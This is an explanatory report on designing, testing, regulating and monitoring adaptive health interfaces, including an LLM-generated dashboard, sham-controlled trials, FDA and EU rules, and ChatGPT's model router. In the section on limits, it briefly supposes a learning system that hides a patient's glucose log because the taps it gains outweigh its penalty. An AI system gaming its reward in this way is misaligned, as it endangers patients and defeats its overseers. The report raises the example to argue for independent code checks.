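The health dashboard by Santilli and colleagues needs no reward and no training on the user's past behaviour. It turns what the user does into written instructions for GPT-5-mini:

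1. *Likes and dislikes.* Each widget, meaning a tile or chart, has a like button and a dislike button. The system stores every click.
2. *Dragging.* When the user moves a widget, the system saves the new order. It treats the top three widgets as the user's current priorities.
3. *Hovers.* The system ignores any hover shorter than 500 milliseconds, adds up the rest for each widget, and picks out the three with the longest totals.
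4. *The prompt.* Software writes a prompt with four main parts, covering the time of day, the dragging and hovering, the likes and dislikes, and the user's profile. It then adds the available data sources and the required format.
5. *The layout.* The model returns a structured list giving each widget's type, title, size and data source. Ordinary code draws the screen from this list, so the model never writes the interface itself.
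6. *The explanation.* The same response contains a health suggestion, a scientific reason for it and an account of why the layout looks as it does, which may not be the real reason.

Each new layout takes five to eight seconds and costs about a fifth of a cent. The approach can combine signals in ways that would otherwise require a long table of rules. For example, it can keep a chart at the top because the user dragged it there and enlarge it because she studied it.

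But the second step can present the system's choices as the user's. If she has never dragged a widget, the top three are the ones the model put there last time. The prompt still describes them as widgets she dragged to the top, so the model receives its own earlier guess as if it were her preference.

Likes and dislikes appear only as instructions in the prompt, such as one to remove a metric. No code checks that the model's output follows them, even though Santilli and colleagues call them hard constraints.

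The six cases in the evaluation are people aged 22 to 67 who filled in a profile and used the dashboard with simulated health readings. Tyler, who wanted to sleep better, gave no further signals, so his layout came from his profile and the time of day. Elena, an athlete, used all three kinds of signal. The system removed the fitness measure she disliked, kept at the top the three widgets she had dragged, and enlarged three she had hovered over.

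Three users disliked four widgets in total, and all four disappeared. The test was small, and a model that ignored a quarter of all dislikes would still have removed all four widgets 32% of the time. Santilli and colleagues checked whether the layouts matched the signals, but not whether the layouts made users better off.

### Marcus and the sleep widget

Marcus, another of the six, is a 45-year-old office worker who wants to lose weight. His simulated record shows eight minutes of exercise and 6.1 hours of sleep. He disliked the widget that breaks down his sleep quality, so the system removed it.

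The app has good reasons to obey him. It is his dashboard, he probably knows that he sleeps badly, and there is little he can do with a chart of sleep stages. Watching the figures might even make him worry about sleep and sleep less. If the button did nothing, he would learn to ignore it, and the app would lose its clearest signal of what he wants. One night of 6.1 hours is also not an emergency.

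The case for a protected minimum of health information begins with the fact that Marcus's click doesn't show why he disliked the widget. He may have disliked the subject, the chart, or the bad news. Sarah, who also wanted to lose weight, disliked the tile with today's step count, but her new layout still had a chart of her weekly steps, which may have suited her better. Marcus's click also applies to readings he hasn't seen yet. If his sleep falls to 4.5 hours a night next month, the dashboard will still leave out the widget, and he can't use the like button to change his mind because it disappears with the widget.

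An item should qualify for the protected minimum only if missing it could cause serious harm and the person is unlikely to notice the problem without it. Without a strict test, the minimum can grow until it covers everything a clinician might find interesting. Ruth's glucose log qualifies because she often can't feel that her glucose is too high, but Marcus's sleep chart doesn't because he will probably notice that he is tired.

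Between full obedience and refusal, several designs give Marcus some of what he wants:

| Design | What Marcus sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | No sleep widget | He may miss a later decline |
| Refuse | The same widget as before | The dislike button does nothing |
| Shrink | A small line with his hours of sleep | It may still show what he wants to avoid |
| Hide with a way back | Nothing on the main page, but sleep stays in a list of hidden items | He has to remember to look |
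| Hide with an agreed alert | Nothing, unless his sleep falls below a limit he has accepted | Someone has to choose a sensible limit |

The last two work well together. When Marcus taps "dislike", the app could offer "Show this more simply", "Hide this chart" and "Hide all sleep data". If he hides the data, it could ask whether he wants a message when his sleep averages less than 5 hours for two weeks. He would hear nothing at an average of 6.1 hours, but at 4.8 he would get a single message, which he could dismiss or turn off for good. The 5-hour limit is only an example, and a clinician should help set the real one.

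For Ruth's glucose log, which her clinic has pinned, the app should offer only a simpler version.

### What a long hover means

Marcus also hovered for a long time over his anxiety chart and his resting heart rate, and the system enlarged both. Under the prompt's rules, a long hover signals deep interest, and the model should respond by adding detail rather than simplifying.

He may well have been interested. He may also have not understood the colours on the anxiety chart, or have understood them and been frightened. If he was confused, he needed a simpler chart or an explanation. If he was frightened, he needed context, such as whether his heart rate was normal, and perhaps someone to talk to. A larger chart could lead a frightened man to check it more often, and the system would count this as further interest.

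The way the system measures hovers makes such loops more likely. A mouse that comes to rest at random will land on a double-width widget twice as often as on a normal one, so enlarging a widget increases its hover time even if nobody looks at it. The prompt ranks widgets instead of requiring a minimum total, so a widget can reach the top three just because the mouse rested on it while Marcus answered the phone.

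Two links could replace much of this guesswork. If Marcus taps "What does this mean?", he probably needs an explanation, and if he taps "Show more", he wants detail. Worry is harder to detect from taps, so an app should not enlarge charts about distress or disease just because someone lingers on them. Links would also work on a phone, which has no mouse to track.

### Limits on the learner

A reward or a prompt can discourage a harmful change but can't rule it out. If a learner loses 10 points for hiding Ruth's glucose log but gains 12 from the extra taps that result, it will hide the log. The limits should therefore be in ordinary code that checks every proposed layout before it reaches the screen, whether the proposal comes from a rule, a trained learner or a language model.

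For Ruth's home page, the specification could look like this:

| Limit | Specification |
|---|---|
| Protected items | The glucose log, warnings and emergency contact keep their place and a minimum size. Only the clinic can change this list. |
| Permitted changes | The learner may reorder the other five tiles or suggest a text size. It may always choose to change nothing. |
| User's choices | Pins, pauses and refusals override the learner. |
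| Cap on changes | The learner may swap two tiles at most once in 30 days. No more than two tiles may be away from their standard places at any time. |
| Fallback layout | If a proposal fails a check, the current layout stays. If the current layout also fails, the phone loads a standard layout stored on it. |
| Logged reasons | The app records each proposal, the data and version behind it, the result of every check, and what appeared on the screen. |

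The numbers are starting points for testing. The cap has two parts because a learner that made only one swap a month could still rearrange all five tiles within a few months. The checker should reject a faulty proposal as a whole rather than repair it, because a layout designed without the glucose log may have no room to add it back.

Oralytics had three fallbacks. Every morning its server prepared a schedule of prompts for the next 70 days, so a phone that missed an update could follow the previous schedule. If the server failed to build a schedule, it gave each prompt a 50% chance of going out. If data arrived damaged, the system stored it but did not learn from it.

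A designer can copy the first and third for a layout, but not the second, because a random layout would make Ruth search for everything, whereas a random prompt does little harm. An empty layout, which Santilli and colleagues describe as one response to an invalid result, would be worse. Even the last working layout may be out of date. If Ruth's doctor has just moved her to insulin and the clinic has protected her dose record, yesterday's layout may not include that record. The app should check an old layout against the current list of protected items before using it again.

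People also have to watch the learner. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) warns that without monitoring, a learner's failures can spread quickly and silently. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) reports that staff in Oralytics checked every day whether anyone had received too many or too few prompts. An engineering fault still made the data from seven of the 79 participants unusable.

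The log should include the proposals that the checker rejected, even though Ruth never saw them. If the learner proposed hiding her glucose log 40 times in a month, the limits worked, but the reward is probably wrong. The developer should correct the reward before it leads to a harmful change that the limits don't cover.

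## Testing an adaptive interface before release

Limits in the code can keep Ruth's glucose log on the screen. But to find out whether the software's other changes help her, a designer has to compare the adaptive app with an equally good version that doesn't adapt. Few evaluations of health interfaces make this comparison.

### What published evaluations leave out

In *Adaptive user interfaces in systems targeting chronic disease*, Wang, Khalajzadeh and colleagues (2023) reviewed 48 studies of interfaces for people with or at risk of chronic disease. They report that tailoring was effective in 92% of the articles. The menu experiments had far more mixed results, and weak methods in the health studies probably explain much of the difference.

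A third of the 48 studies tested their interface on ten people or fewer, and none justified the number it chose. Only 8% were field experiments. Of the 29 evaluations the review lists in more detail, 14 gave each participant a single session, and only three have a listed duration of three months or more, although chronic diseases usually last for life. The review counts 26 of the 29 as effective, including one that gave ten people with stroke two sessions of two minutes each.

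The main problem is that researchers most often tested the app as a whole, which larger samples would not have solved. Suppose patients record more glucose readings after receiving an app with reminders, charts, messages from a nurse and tiles that rearrange themselves. Wang and colleagues point out that such a result is weak evidence that the adaptation helped, because any of the other features could have caused the improvement.

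Patients may also improve without the app, for instance if they joined the study when doing unusually badly. Hietbrink, Lansink and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of dynamically tailored eHealth interventions*, examined 61 programs that keep adjusting their support for exercise or diet. Many groups using these programs improved over time, but it was unclear whether they did better than the control groups.

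Even a comparison with a non-adaptive version can mislead. Van Velsen, van der Geest and colleagues (2008), in *User-centered evaluation of adaptive and adaptable systems*, found such a comparison in 14 of 63 evaluations from many fields. They warn that a system with its personalisation removed is often a poor basis for comparison, because nobody designed it to work that way.

### Four versions of the same app

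In a fair test of Ruth's app, the researchers would randomly give each patient one of four versions:

- *Static*: a good fixed screen, with text enlarged to suit the patient on the first day and tiles in the order that most pilot users needed.
- *Adaptable*: the same starting screen, which patients can rearrange after seeing a finished example.
- *Adaptive*: the same starting screen, which the software changes.
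- *Sham*: the static screen, which the researchers describe to patients as adaptive.

All four versions need the same content, reminders and protected items. Each pair then answers a different question:

| Comparison | Question |
|---|---|
| Adaptive and static | Is the adaptive app better than a good fixed screen? |
| Adaptive and adaptable | Is it better for the system or the patient to make the changes? |
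| Adaptive and sham | Do the changes help, when both groups believe that the app adapts? |
| Sham and static | What does the claim of adaptation do by itself? |

Each patient should use only one version, because habits learned on one screen would interfere with using the other. The researchers should also report how often the adaptive version changed and how often its predictions were right, since a result for an app with 90% accuracy may not hold at 60%. Findlater and Gajos describe a way to control accuracy in laboratory tasks. Every participant makes the same sequence of selections, and the researchers adjust the algorithm's predictions until they reach the chosen level.

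A planned trial of Wysa for Chronic Pain, a mental health app, uses part of this design. According to *Evaluating and Optimizing Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions in a Digital Mental Health Intervention*, one group will get the app with its adaptive prompts and the other will get it without them. The first trial will last four weeks and mainly measure how often the prompts appear and how often people respond.

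### What people report when nothing adapts

The sham is necessary because people may rate an interface more highly if they merely believe that an AI is adapting it. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which people were told that an AI would read their stress through a webcam and adjust the difficulty of word puzzles, but nothing adapted. The 75 participants in the final analysis expected to solve 24 of 40 puzzles with the AI and 21 without it. Afterwards they rated their performance higher with the AI, although they had solved 61% of the puzzles either way.

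In another experiment by the same researchers, each of 255 people got only one description. The webcam description made no significant difference, but a simpler one about adapting to mistakes raised both expectations and later ratings. Because the wording can affect ratings, the sham and adaptive groups should get the same description.

Warning people doesn't reliably remove the effect. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, asked 64 people to identify letters that flashed on a screen, and told half of them that the AI had made earlier users perform worse and feel more stressed. Both groups thought they did better with the AI, estimating 142 correct answers out of 200 with it and 130 without. They also responded slightly faster when they believed it was on (604 milliseconds versus 611). Practice made a larger difference, cutting response times by 23 milliseconds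 between the first and second halves of the experiment.

In the newest study, *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) gave 28 students an ordinary computer mouse and falsely told them that AI supported it in two of three rounds. The claim raised expected performance from 3.6 to about 5.6 on a seven-point scale, but speed, errors, workload and usability ratings did not differ significantly. Yet in interviews, students described one of the fake AI settings as "smoother" and "faster", and none suspected a trick. A vendor's quotations from satisfied users are therefore weak evidence that the adaptation works.

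Claims of personalisation can also affect symptoms. In *Presenting a sham treatment as personalised increases the placebo effect* (2023), Sandra, Olson and colleagues applied painful heat to the arms of 85 healthy adults and gave them a fake pain-relief machine. Those who believed the machine was set to their genes and physiology reported a drop in pain of 5.8 points out of 100, compared with 1.4 points for those told only that it worked in general. The researchers had first made the machine convincing by secretly lowering the heat while it was on, which an app maker can't do.

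In these studies, false claims usually raised expectations, sometimes raised ratings after use, and had little or no effect on speed or errors. A sham condition therefore matters most in trials that rely on satisfaction, perceived control or reported symptoms.

### Making the sham believable

*Challenges With the Use of Digital Sham* (Bos, Preller and colleagues, 2023) reviewed trials of digital treatments for neurological and psychiatric disorders. Of 313 comparative studies, 68 used a sham, and none had validated it beforehand. A sham that is duller than the real app can make the app look effective even if its active part does nothing, while a sham that keeps some of the active part can hide a real benefit.

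The sham version of Ruth's app starts with good text and a good layout, as all four versions do, so it should be just as pleasant to use as the others. But over several weeks, patients may notice that nothing moves. To make this less likely, the app could show everyone in the sham and adaptive groups the same weekly message that it has reviewed their layout. Patients should agree beforehand that the description of their version may be untrue, and the researchers should tell them the truth afterwards.

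A small pilot can check whether people believe the sham. In *Development of a Sham Smartphone App for Opioid Use Disorder*, all but one participant thought the sham was an active treatment, and participants' depression and quality of life did not change significantly. The researchers had set these criteria in advance. At the end of the main trial, patients should also say whether they think their app adapted. If 80% of the adaptive group and only 40% of the sham group think so, that difference in belief could still explain a difference in ratings.

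### What to measure

| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Time and errors on set tasks | Whether the screen saves effort | Whether patients remember to do the task at home |
| Correct predictions of the next change | Whether patients understand how the app behaves | Whether the changes are useful |
| Ratings of perceived control | Whether patients feel in charge | Whether the controls work |
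| Overrides and reversals | Which changes patients reject | Whether they approve of the rest |
| Missed information | What patients overlook on a screen | How often they would overlook it at home |
| Health outcomes | Whether patients' health improves | Which feature helped, unless the versions differ only in that feature |

To measure how well participants can predict the interface, the researchers can ask, "Which tile will be first tomorrow?" and compare the answer with the next day's screen. The static version is a useful baseline because almost everyone using it should answer correctly. To measure missed information, the researchers can place a warning on the screen and later ask participants what it was about.

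Counts of reversed changes can mislead because patients reverse only the changes they notice. Suppose two apps each make 100 changes and patients reverse five in each. If patients noticed 90 of the changes in the first app but only 20 in the second, they rejected 6% of those they noticed in the first and 25% in the second. The researchers should therefore ask patients which of a sample of changes they noticed, as well as counting taps on "Undo". Van Velsen and colleagues also recommend combining logs with interviews, because a log may show that someone skipped a page but not why.

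Which health outcome to measure depends on what the vendor claims. If the vendor claims that patients will log more readings, the researchers can count readings. If it claims that patients' blood sugar will improve, the trial has to measure HbA1c and last about three months or longer, since HbA1c reflects blood sugar over the preceding months.

### Four situations to test

Patients should do the following tasks with practice data, so that no false dose enters a real record.

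In a test of routine use, patients log a reading and check their steps in the first week and again in the twelfth. The difference between the two weeks shows how much they have learned.

To test a sudden change in health, the researcher tells patients that their doctor has moved them to insulin and asks them to record a dose. Drivers in Lavie and Meyer's experiment did worse on unfamiliar tasks when the system was fully adaptive, so the report should list the results for this unfamiliar task separately.

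To test how patients respond to a wrong inference, the researcher loads a history in which the patient spent a week in hospital and nurses took the readings. The software detects a week without activity and moves the glucose chart down the page. The researcher records whether patients notice, whether they can work out the reason, and how long they take to move the chart back.

To test how a long break affects patients, researchers have them stop using the app for four weeks and then repeat the routine tasks. People forget some of any layout, so the researchers should compare how much patients slow down on the static and adaptive screens. If the average task time rises from 3 to 5 seconds on the static screen and from 2.5 to 6 on the adaptive one, adaptation has made returning harder, even though the adaptive screen was faster before the break.

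### Why one hour is not enough

In an hour, Ruth could open her glucose log 60 times, as many as in two months of opening it once every morning. But she would have no nights in between to forget the layout, and the software would have no real history to learn her habits from, so the researcher would have to invent one.

A short session can make an adaptive app look better or worse than it is. Ruth may be slow at first with a screen she would master in a month. She may also welcome a helpful question on the first day and be tired of it by the fortieth. A 12-week trial at home could show both effects, with supervised sessions at the start, at the end and after the four-week break.

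Researchers can also test prompts with a micro-randomised trial, which randomises each person many times. *Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence* describes a planned trial in which each person randomly gets one of three kinds of reminder at every scheduled mealtime, and researchers check whether they log a meal within two hours. The researchers can then see whether a kind of reminder loses its effect over time. This method would be a poor way to test layouts, because a screen that changes at random several times a day is unpredictable whatever the software has learned.

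### How many patients the trial needs

Suppose the harmful error is recording a dose that the patient has not taken. If a share *p*₁ of patients make this error at least once with the static version and a share *p*₂ with the adaptive one, the number of patients needed in each group is about:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The factor 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². It gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. If adaptation doubles the share of patients who make the error from 1% to 2%, the calculation is:

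*n* = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001 = 2,313

Comparing just these two versions would therefore take more than 4,600 patients. Each group would need 196 patients if the error were ten times as common (10% and 20%), or about 23,500 if it were a tenth as common (0.1% and 0.2%).

If an error affects 2% of patients, a trial with ten patients in the adaptive group has an 82% chance of missing it. Even if none of 30 patients experiences the error, the true rate could still be almost 10%. A vendor's report of "no safety problems" in a study of this size is therefore very weak evidence that the interface is safe.

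Giving each patient more tasks helps less than it seems to, because each person tends to repeat the same mistakes. If 100 patients do 20 tasks each and results from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the 2,000 results provide only about as much information as 690 independent ones.

Researchers can instead stage situations in which errors are more likely, for example by showing the wrong dose at the top of the screen. If this raises the two versions' error rates to 10% and 20%, a trial with 196 patients per group can show which version leads to more mistakes, but not how often those mistakes would happen at home.

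### Setting pass and fail criteria

The researchers should write down and date the criteria before they see any results. If they test ten unrelated measures and the app affects none of them, they have about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. A vendor who chooses the main measure after seeing the results can nearly always find a favorable one to advertise.

For safety measures, the criterion should set the largest increase in harm that clinicians would accept, and the trial should have to rule out anything larger. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because a small trial will seldom detect one. Suppose the limit is 5 percentage points and 10% of patients miss a staged warning with either version. With 196 patients per group, the uncertainty is about 6 points in each direction, so the app would fail even if both groups did equally well. The trial would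 need about 565 patients per group to have an 80% chance of passing an app that is no worse.

The table gives possible criteria for Ruth's app. Clinicians and patients should help set the actual numbers.

| To pass | If the app fails |
|---|---|
| No protected item moves or disappears in any situation | Do not release it; correct the fault and repeat the test |
| The 95% confidence interval rules out more than 5 extra missed warnings per 100 patients, compared with the static version | Do not release the adaptive version |
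| After the change to insulin, patients take on average no more than 3 seconds longer to find the dose record than with the static version | Stop automatic layout changes when treatment changes, then retest |
| At least 90% of patients who notice the wrong inference reverse it within two minutes without help | Redesign the notice and the undo button, then retest |
| In week 12, routine tasks take at least 10% less time than with both the static and the adaptable versions | Release the better of those two versions instead |
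| Patients rate their control higher than the sham group does | Drop any claim that adaptation makes patients feel more in control |
| If the vendor claims better blood sugar, HbA1c falls further than in the sham group, by an amount that clinicians chose in advance | Drop the health claim |

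## Managing changes after release

An app that has passed its tests keeps changing after release. Its learning algorithm adapts the screen to each patient while the company's updates change it for everyone, so a patient may see a combination that no one has tested.

### Two kinds of change on one screen

The code that checks the learner's proposals must also run after every update, or it will miss problems caused by an update combined with a change the user has already accepted. Suppose Ruth has accepted larger text, and in March the company adds a banner above the tiles to announce a new sleep report. Testers tried the larger text months earlier, without the banner, and they now try the new version only at the standard text size. Everything fits in both tests. On Ruth's small phone, however, the large text and the banner together push the low-glucose warning off the first screen.

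The number of possible screens depends on how much freedom the learner has. Ruth's learner can reorder five tiles but may have only two out of place at once, which allows 11 orders, the standard one and ten swaps. With four text sizes and three phone sizes, that makes 132 screens, few enough for a computer to draw and check before each update. Without the two-tile limit, there would be 1,440. The dashboard by Santilli and colleagues draws on fourteen metrics, and choosing six of them in any order gives more than two million layouts. For a dashboard like that, the developer can instead collect patients' current layouts, apply the update to each, and check for missing or covered protected items.

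Releasing an update to a small random group first will often miss rare faults. If a fault affects 10 people in 100,000, a first group of 1,000 random users has about a 90% chance of including none of them. The first group should therefore include extra users with large text, small phones or unusual layouts. The developer could also pause automatic adaptation for two weeks after each update. If a user stops logging her glucose in that time, the developer will know that automatic adaptation didn't rearrange her interface.

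### US rules for medical devices that change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that counts as a medical device. A manufacturer generally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has let manufacturers get a list of future changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which is not binding, describes what such a plan should contain for AI software. The FDA issued the current version in August 2025.

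A plan has three parts. The first lists the specific changes. The second sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each one, with pass criteria fixed beforehand. The third weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together. If a change fails its criteria, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the change. A significant change that is missing from the plan or departs from the agreed method will probably need a new application.

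The plan should also state whether software will make the changes automatically and whether they will be the same for everyone. The FDA will consider automatic changes but regards them as more complex, and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for them. Changes may differ between hospitals or individual patients if the plan explains which local conditions justify this. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer retrains ventilator software for patients with a particular condition and installs the new version only at the relevant sites.

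The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators coordinate their rules, comes closest to addressing the problem with Ruth's banner. Its *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) advises manufacturers to consider carefully how changes for everyone interact with changes for individual patients, which it warns some countries may not allow. It also calls for continued monitoring of cumulative changes.

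These plans cover changes to the device, which for AI usually means retraining the model. If a fixed model arranges tiles differently for each patient, the device is arguably doing what the FDA authorised, and the manufacturer should have included those layouts in the original application. If the model instead retrains itself on each patient's taps, that is an automatic local change. The two can look identical on the screen, so a buyer has to ask the vendor whether the model retrains itself.

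Buyers can also ask some of the questions that the FDA suggests manufacturers consider. Can users read about an update before installing it, or opt out? How will the manufacturer find problems that affect only some groups of patients? When will it go back to the previous version? Asking these questions does not give patients a right to refuse an update.

### Wellness apps and language models

Many adaptive health apps never reach this process. Under *General Wellness* (2026), the FDA does not intend to examine low-risk products meant only for general wellness, such as exercise trackers and sleep apps. This policy excludes glucose meters, continuous glucose monitors and anything intended to guide treatment decisions. A plain glucose diary may still escape review because, under a separate policy on device software, the FDA does not intend to enforce its requirements for apps that help patients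 manage a disease without suggesting specific treatment.

An app can stop being a wellness product when it adapts, because the FDA considers the user interface as well as the advertising. A screen that recommends a specific clinical action disqualifies the product. The screen may suggest that seeing a professional could help, as long as it doesn't name a disease or call the reading abnormal. Santilli and colleagues' dashboard has a language model write a health suggestion with every new layout. A company that wants such a dashboard to remain a wellness product must keep controlling what the model can write long after release.

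The boundary is unclear in places. The FDA excludes interfaces that refer to specific diseases, yet accepts the claim that healthy habits "may help living well with type 2 diabetes". The exclusion is probably meant for sensors, since it follows a passage about them, but a company making a diabetes app should ask the agency.

Rules for medical devices that use generative AI, which includes language models, are still at an early stage. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked how to assess and monitor these devices. The paper is not even draft guidance, as Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target*. One difficulty is that many of these devices run on another company's model, which may change even if the manufacturer doesn't change its own software. The law firm Katten (2026) notes that monitoring may have to cover that model too.

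### What the EU requires, and when

The EU's AI Act has separate duties on transparency and human oversight. Under Article 50, providers must ensure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. That duty has applied since August 2, 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Act was amended in July, but the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms that the amendments did not postpone this duty. Providers must also mark AI-generated text so that software can detect it, though those with systems already on the market before August had until December 2, 2026, to comply.

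Article 50 requires a health app to disclose its AI but not to explain each change. The app could meet the disclosure duty with one sentence on its opening screen and still move Ruth's tiles without telling her.

Article 14 requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. They may be hospital staff, so the article does not necessarily give patients any control. These rules will apply from December 2, 2027, to stand-alone high-risk systems and from August 2, 2028, to those in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The second group generally includes medical devices that need assessment by an outside body. As of December 2026, no adaptive health interface has to comply with Article 14, although EU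 medical device law already applies to those that are medical devices.

The Act also has an equivalent of the American plans. If a high-risk system keeps learning after release, it does not need a new assessment for changes that the provider specified in the first one.

| Adaptive interface | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Step or sleep app that rearranges its charts | Usually outside device review if it is low risk and makes only wellness claims | Usually not high-risk; Article 50 may apply |
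| Glucose diary without treatment advice | Probably no enforcement | Depends on whether it is a medical device |
| App that turns glucose readings into treatment advice | Medical device | Medical device; probably high-risk from August 2028 |
| Layout that follows a simple hand-written rule | Depends on the app's purpose; the AI guidance does not cover the rule | Probably not an AI system under the Act |
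| Record screen that highlights data for doctors | Depends partly on whether doctors can check the basis for its suggestions | Depends on its medical purpose |

Many of the interfaces that patients use most fall outside these rules. For these, buyers, through their contracts, and developers, through their own monitoring, have to provide much of the oversight that a regulator otherwise would.

### When ChatGPT began choosing the model

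ChatGPT, a consumer product rather than a medical device, shows what can happen when a company updates a product for everyone and also begins making automatic choices for each user. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed older models from most users' menus. Software called a router now chose between a fast model and one that reasons for longer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, the router considered the type and difficulty of the conversation and kept learning from signals such as users switching models.

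OpenAI had described the router at launch, but many users had no warning that GPT-4o would disappear. Some had built their work around a particular model, and others missed GPT-4o's warmer tone. The router also broke down on the first day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", and promised to make it clearer which model was answering. Until then, a user who got a poor answer could not easily tell whether the model or the router had caused it.

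OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days and added a choice of "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", so users could keep the automatic choice or override it. Altman also promised plenty of notice before any future removal, and OpenAI gave two weeks' notice when it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

The second change was harder to judge. On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had selected. It said that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently. A week earlier, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide had sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT.

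Later that month, people who had selected GPT-4o noticed that another model was answering their emotional messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained that the switch was temporary and applied to one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Some users objected that they were paying for a model they did not always get, even when they were in no danger. OpenAI introduced parental controls that month but gave adults no setting to turn off the safety routing.

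Someone in acute distress, like a patient with low blood sugar, may be in a poor state to approve a change of model, so OpenAI had a good reason not to ask first. But that reason doesn't explain why OpenAI told users which model was active only when they asked. People ask only if they already suspect a switch, and a short label beside the reply would have told everyone. A health app that switches models for safety should show such a label. It should also let users report mistaken switches, because those reports are one of the few ways to find out how often the detector is wrong.

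### Filtering medication alerts

Hospital software warns doctors about drug interactions, allergies and unusual doses, and doctors dismiss most of the warnings. Filtering out some alerts might draw more attention to the rest, but it can also hide an important one. Liu, Kawamoto and colleagues (2022), in *The potential for leveraging machine learning to filter medication alerts*, tested this kind of filtering on about 3.5 million alerts from one year at University of Utah Health. Their models used details of the order, the patient and the clinician to predict which alerts the clinician would ignore.

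The researchers set the filter to keep 99% of the alerts that clinicians had acted on. At that setting, the best model could remove 54.1% of all alerts, and clinicians had acted on 19.2% of those it kept. If these rates held for the whole year, the filter would hide about 1.9 million alerts, including roughly 3,100, or one in 600, that clinicians had acted on.

The researchers used old records, and the clinicians had already seen every warning, so the experiment doesn't show whether hiding some alerts would lead doctors to read the rest more carefully or would harm patients. It also measured misses by what clinicians did, which is not always what they should have done. If doctors often dismiss a warning about a dangerous combination when they are tired, the model learns to hide it.

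Before using such a filter, a hospital has to decide who can see the alerts it hides. The prescribing doctor could have a "Show hidden alerts" link, and a pharmacist could review the serious ones. Because the model uses details about the clinician, two doctors treating the same patient might see different alerts, and each might assume the other had seen a warning. A visible record of hidden alerts would prevent this. The record might also affect the filter's legal status. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the more of a "black box" such software is to clinicians, the greater the risk that the FDA will treat it as a device.

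The hospital should also keep showing a small random sample of the alerts that the filter would hide, apart from those that must always appear. Otherwise, the hospital would no longer learn how doctors respond to these alerts, and the filter could get worse without anyone noticing. At Utah's volume, a 1% sample would be about 19,000 alerts a year, and doctors would act on about 31 of them. If they acted on 80, the hospital would need to review the filter.

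### What to monitor, and when to go back

Adaptive apps for patients need a similar comparison. When the company releases an update, it can leave a random 5% of users on the previous version for a month, unless the update fixes a safety or security fault. Comparing the two groups separates the effect of the update from the effects of holidays, new patients and other changes that affect both groups.

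The table gives starting points for an app like Ruth's. The company should set its own triggers before release, using its normal figures and advice from clinicians.

| Signal | How to count it | Trigger for rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal rate | Share of automatic changes that users undo within seven days | Above 10% and at least twice the rate on the old version |
| Repeated searching | Share of visits in which the user opens two or more wrong screens before the right one | At least a quarter higher than on the old version |
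| Abandoned tasks | Share of readings or doses that users start to enter but don't save within ten minutes | At least 2 percentage points higher than on the old version |
| Complaints | Messages about missing or moved items, per 10,000 users | Twice the rate on the old version, or one confirmed case of a hidden warning or a wrong dose record |
| Differences between groups | The four measures above, by age, text size, phone size, use of a screen reader and recent change of treatment | Any group reaches a trigger, even if the average does not |

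Just as the reversal rate misses changes that patients don't notice, the count of abandoned tasks misses patients who can't find the glucose log and so never start a reading. The company should also count the readings that a clinic expected but never received.

Averages can hide serious problems in a small group. Suppose 5% of users have the largest text size, and an update raises the share of tasks they abandon from 4% to 12%. These patients may be the ones who most need the app to adapt, but if the rate stays at 4% for everyone else, the overall figure rises only to 4.4%, far below the trigger.

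Checking many groups produces false alarms. Four measures in six groups make 24 checks a week. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the company can expect about one a week. It could wait to act until a group reaches a trigger two weeks in a row, which would cut false alarms to about one every four months if the weeks were independent. It should never wait for a second week to act on a hidden warning or a wrong dose record.

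The learner should stop making changes as soon as any measure reaches its trigger, and stay paused while someone investigates. If a protected item is missing, the software should restore the last safe layout immediately. For any other problem, a named person needs the authority to order a rollback, including at weekends.

A rollback can affect thousands of people and several kinds of data, while a patient's undo button reverses one change on one screen. The company needs dated copies of the old software and of each user model from before the update, because the old version may not be able to read data the learner has stored since. The rollback must preserve any readings, doses, pins and privacy choices that patients have entered since the update. Staff should practise the procedure on test accounts before release.

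Rolling back an update changes the screen again, and patients who have learned the new layout must relearn the old one. Few will have learned it after two days, but many will have after two months. By then, the company may do better to restore the old layout only for the group having trouble with the new one and fix the update for everyone else. Those who get the old layout back should see a short notice explaining what moved and whether any readings or doses need checking.
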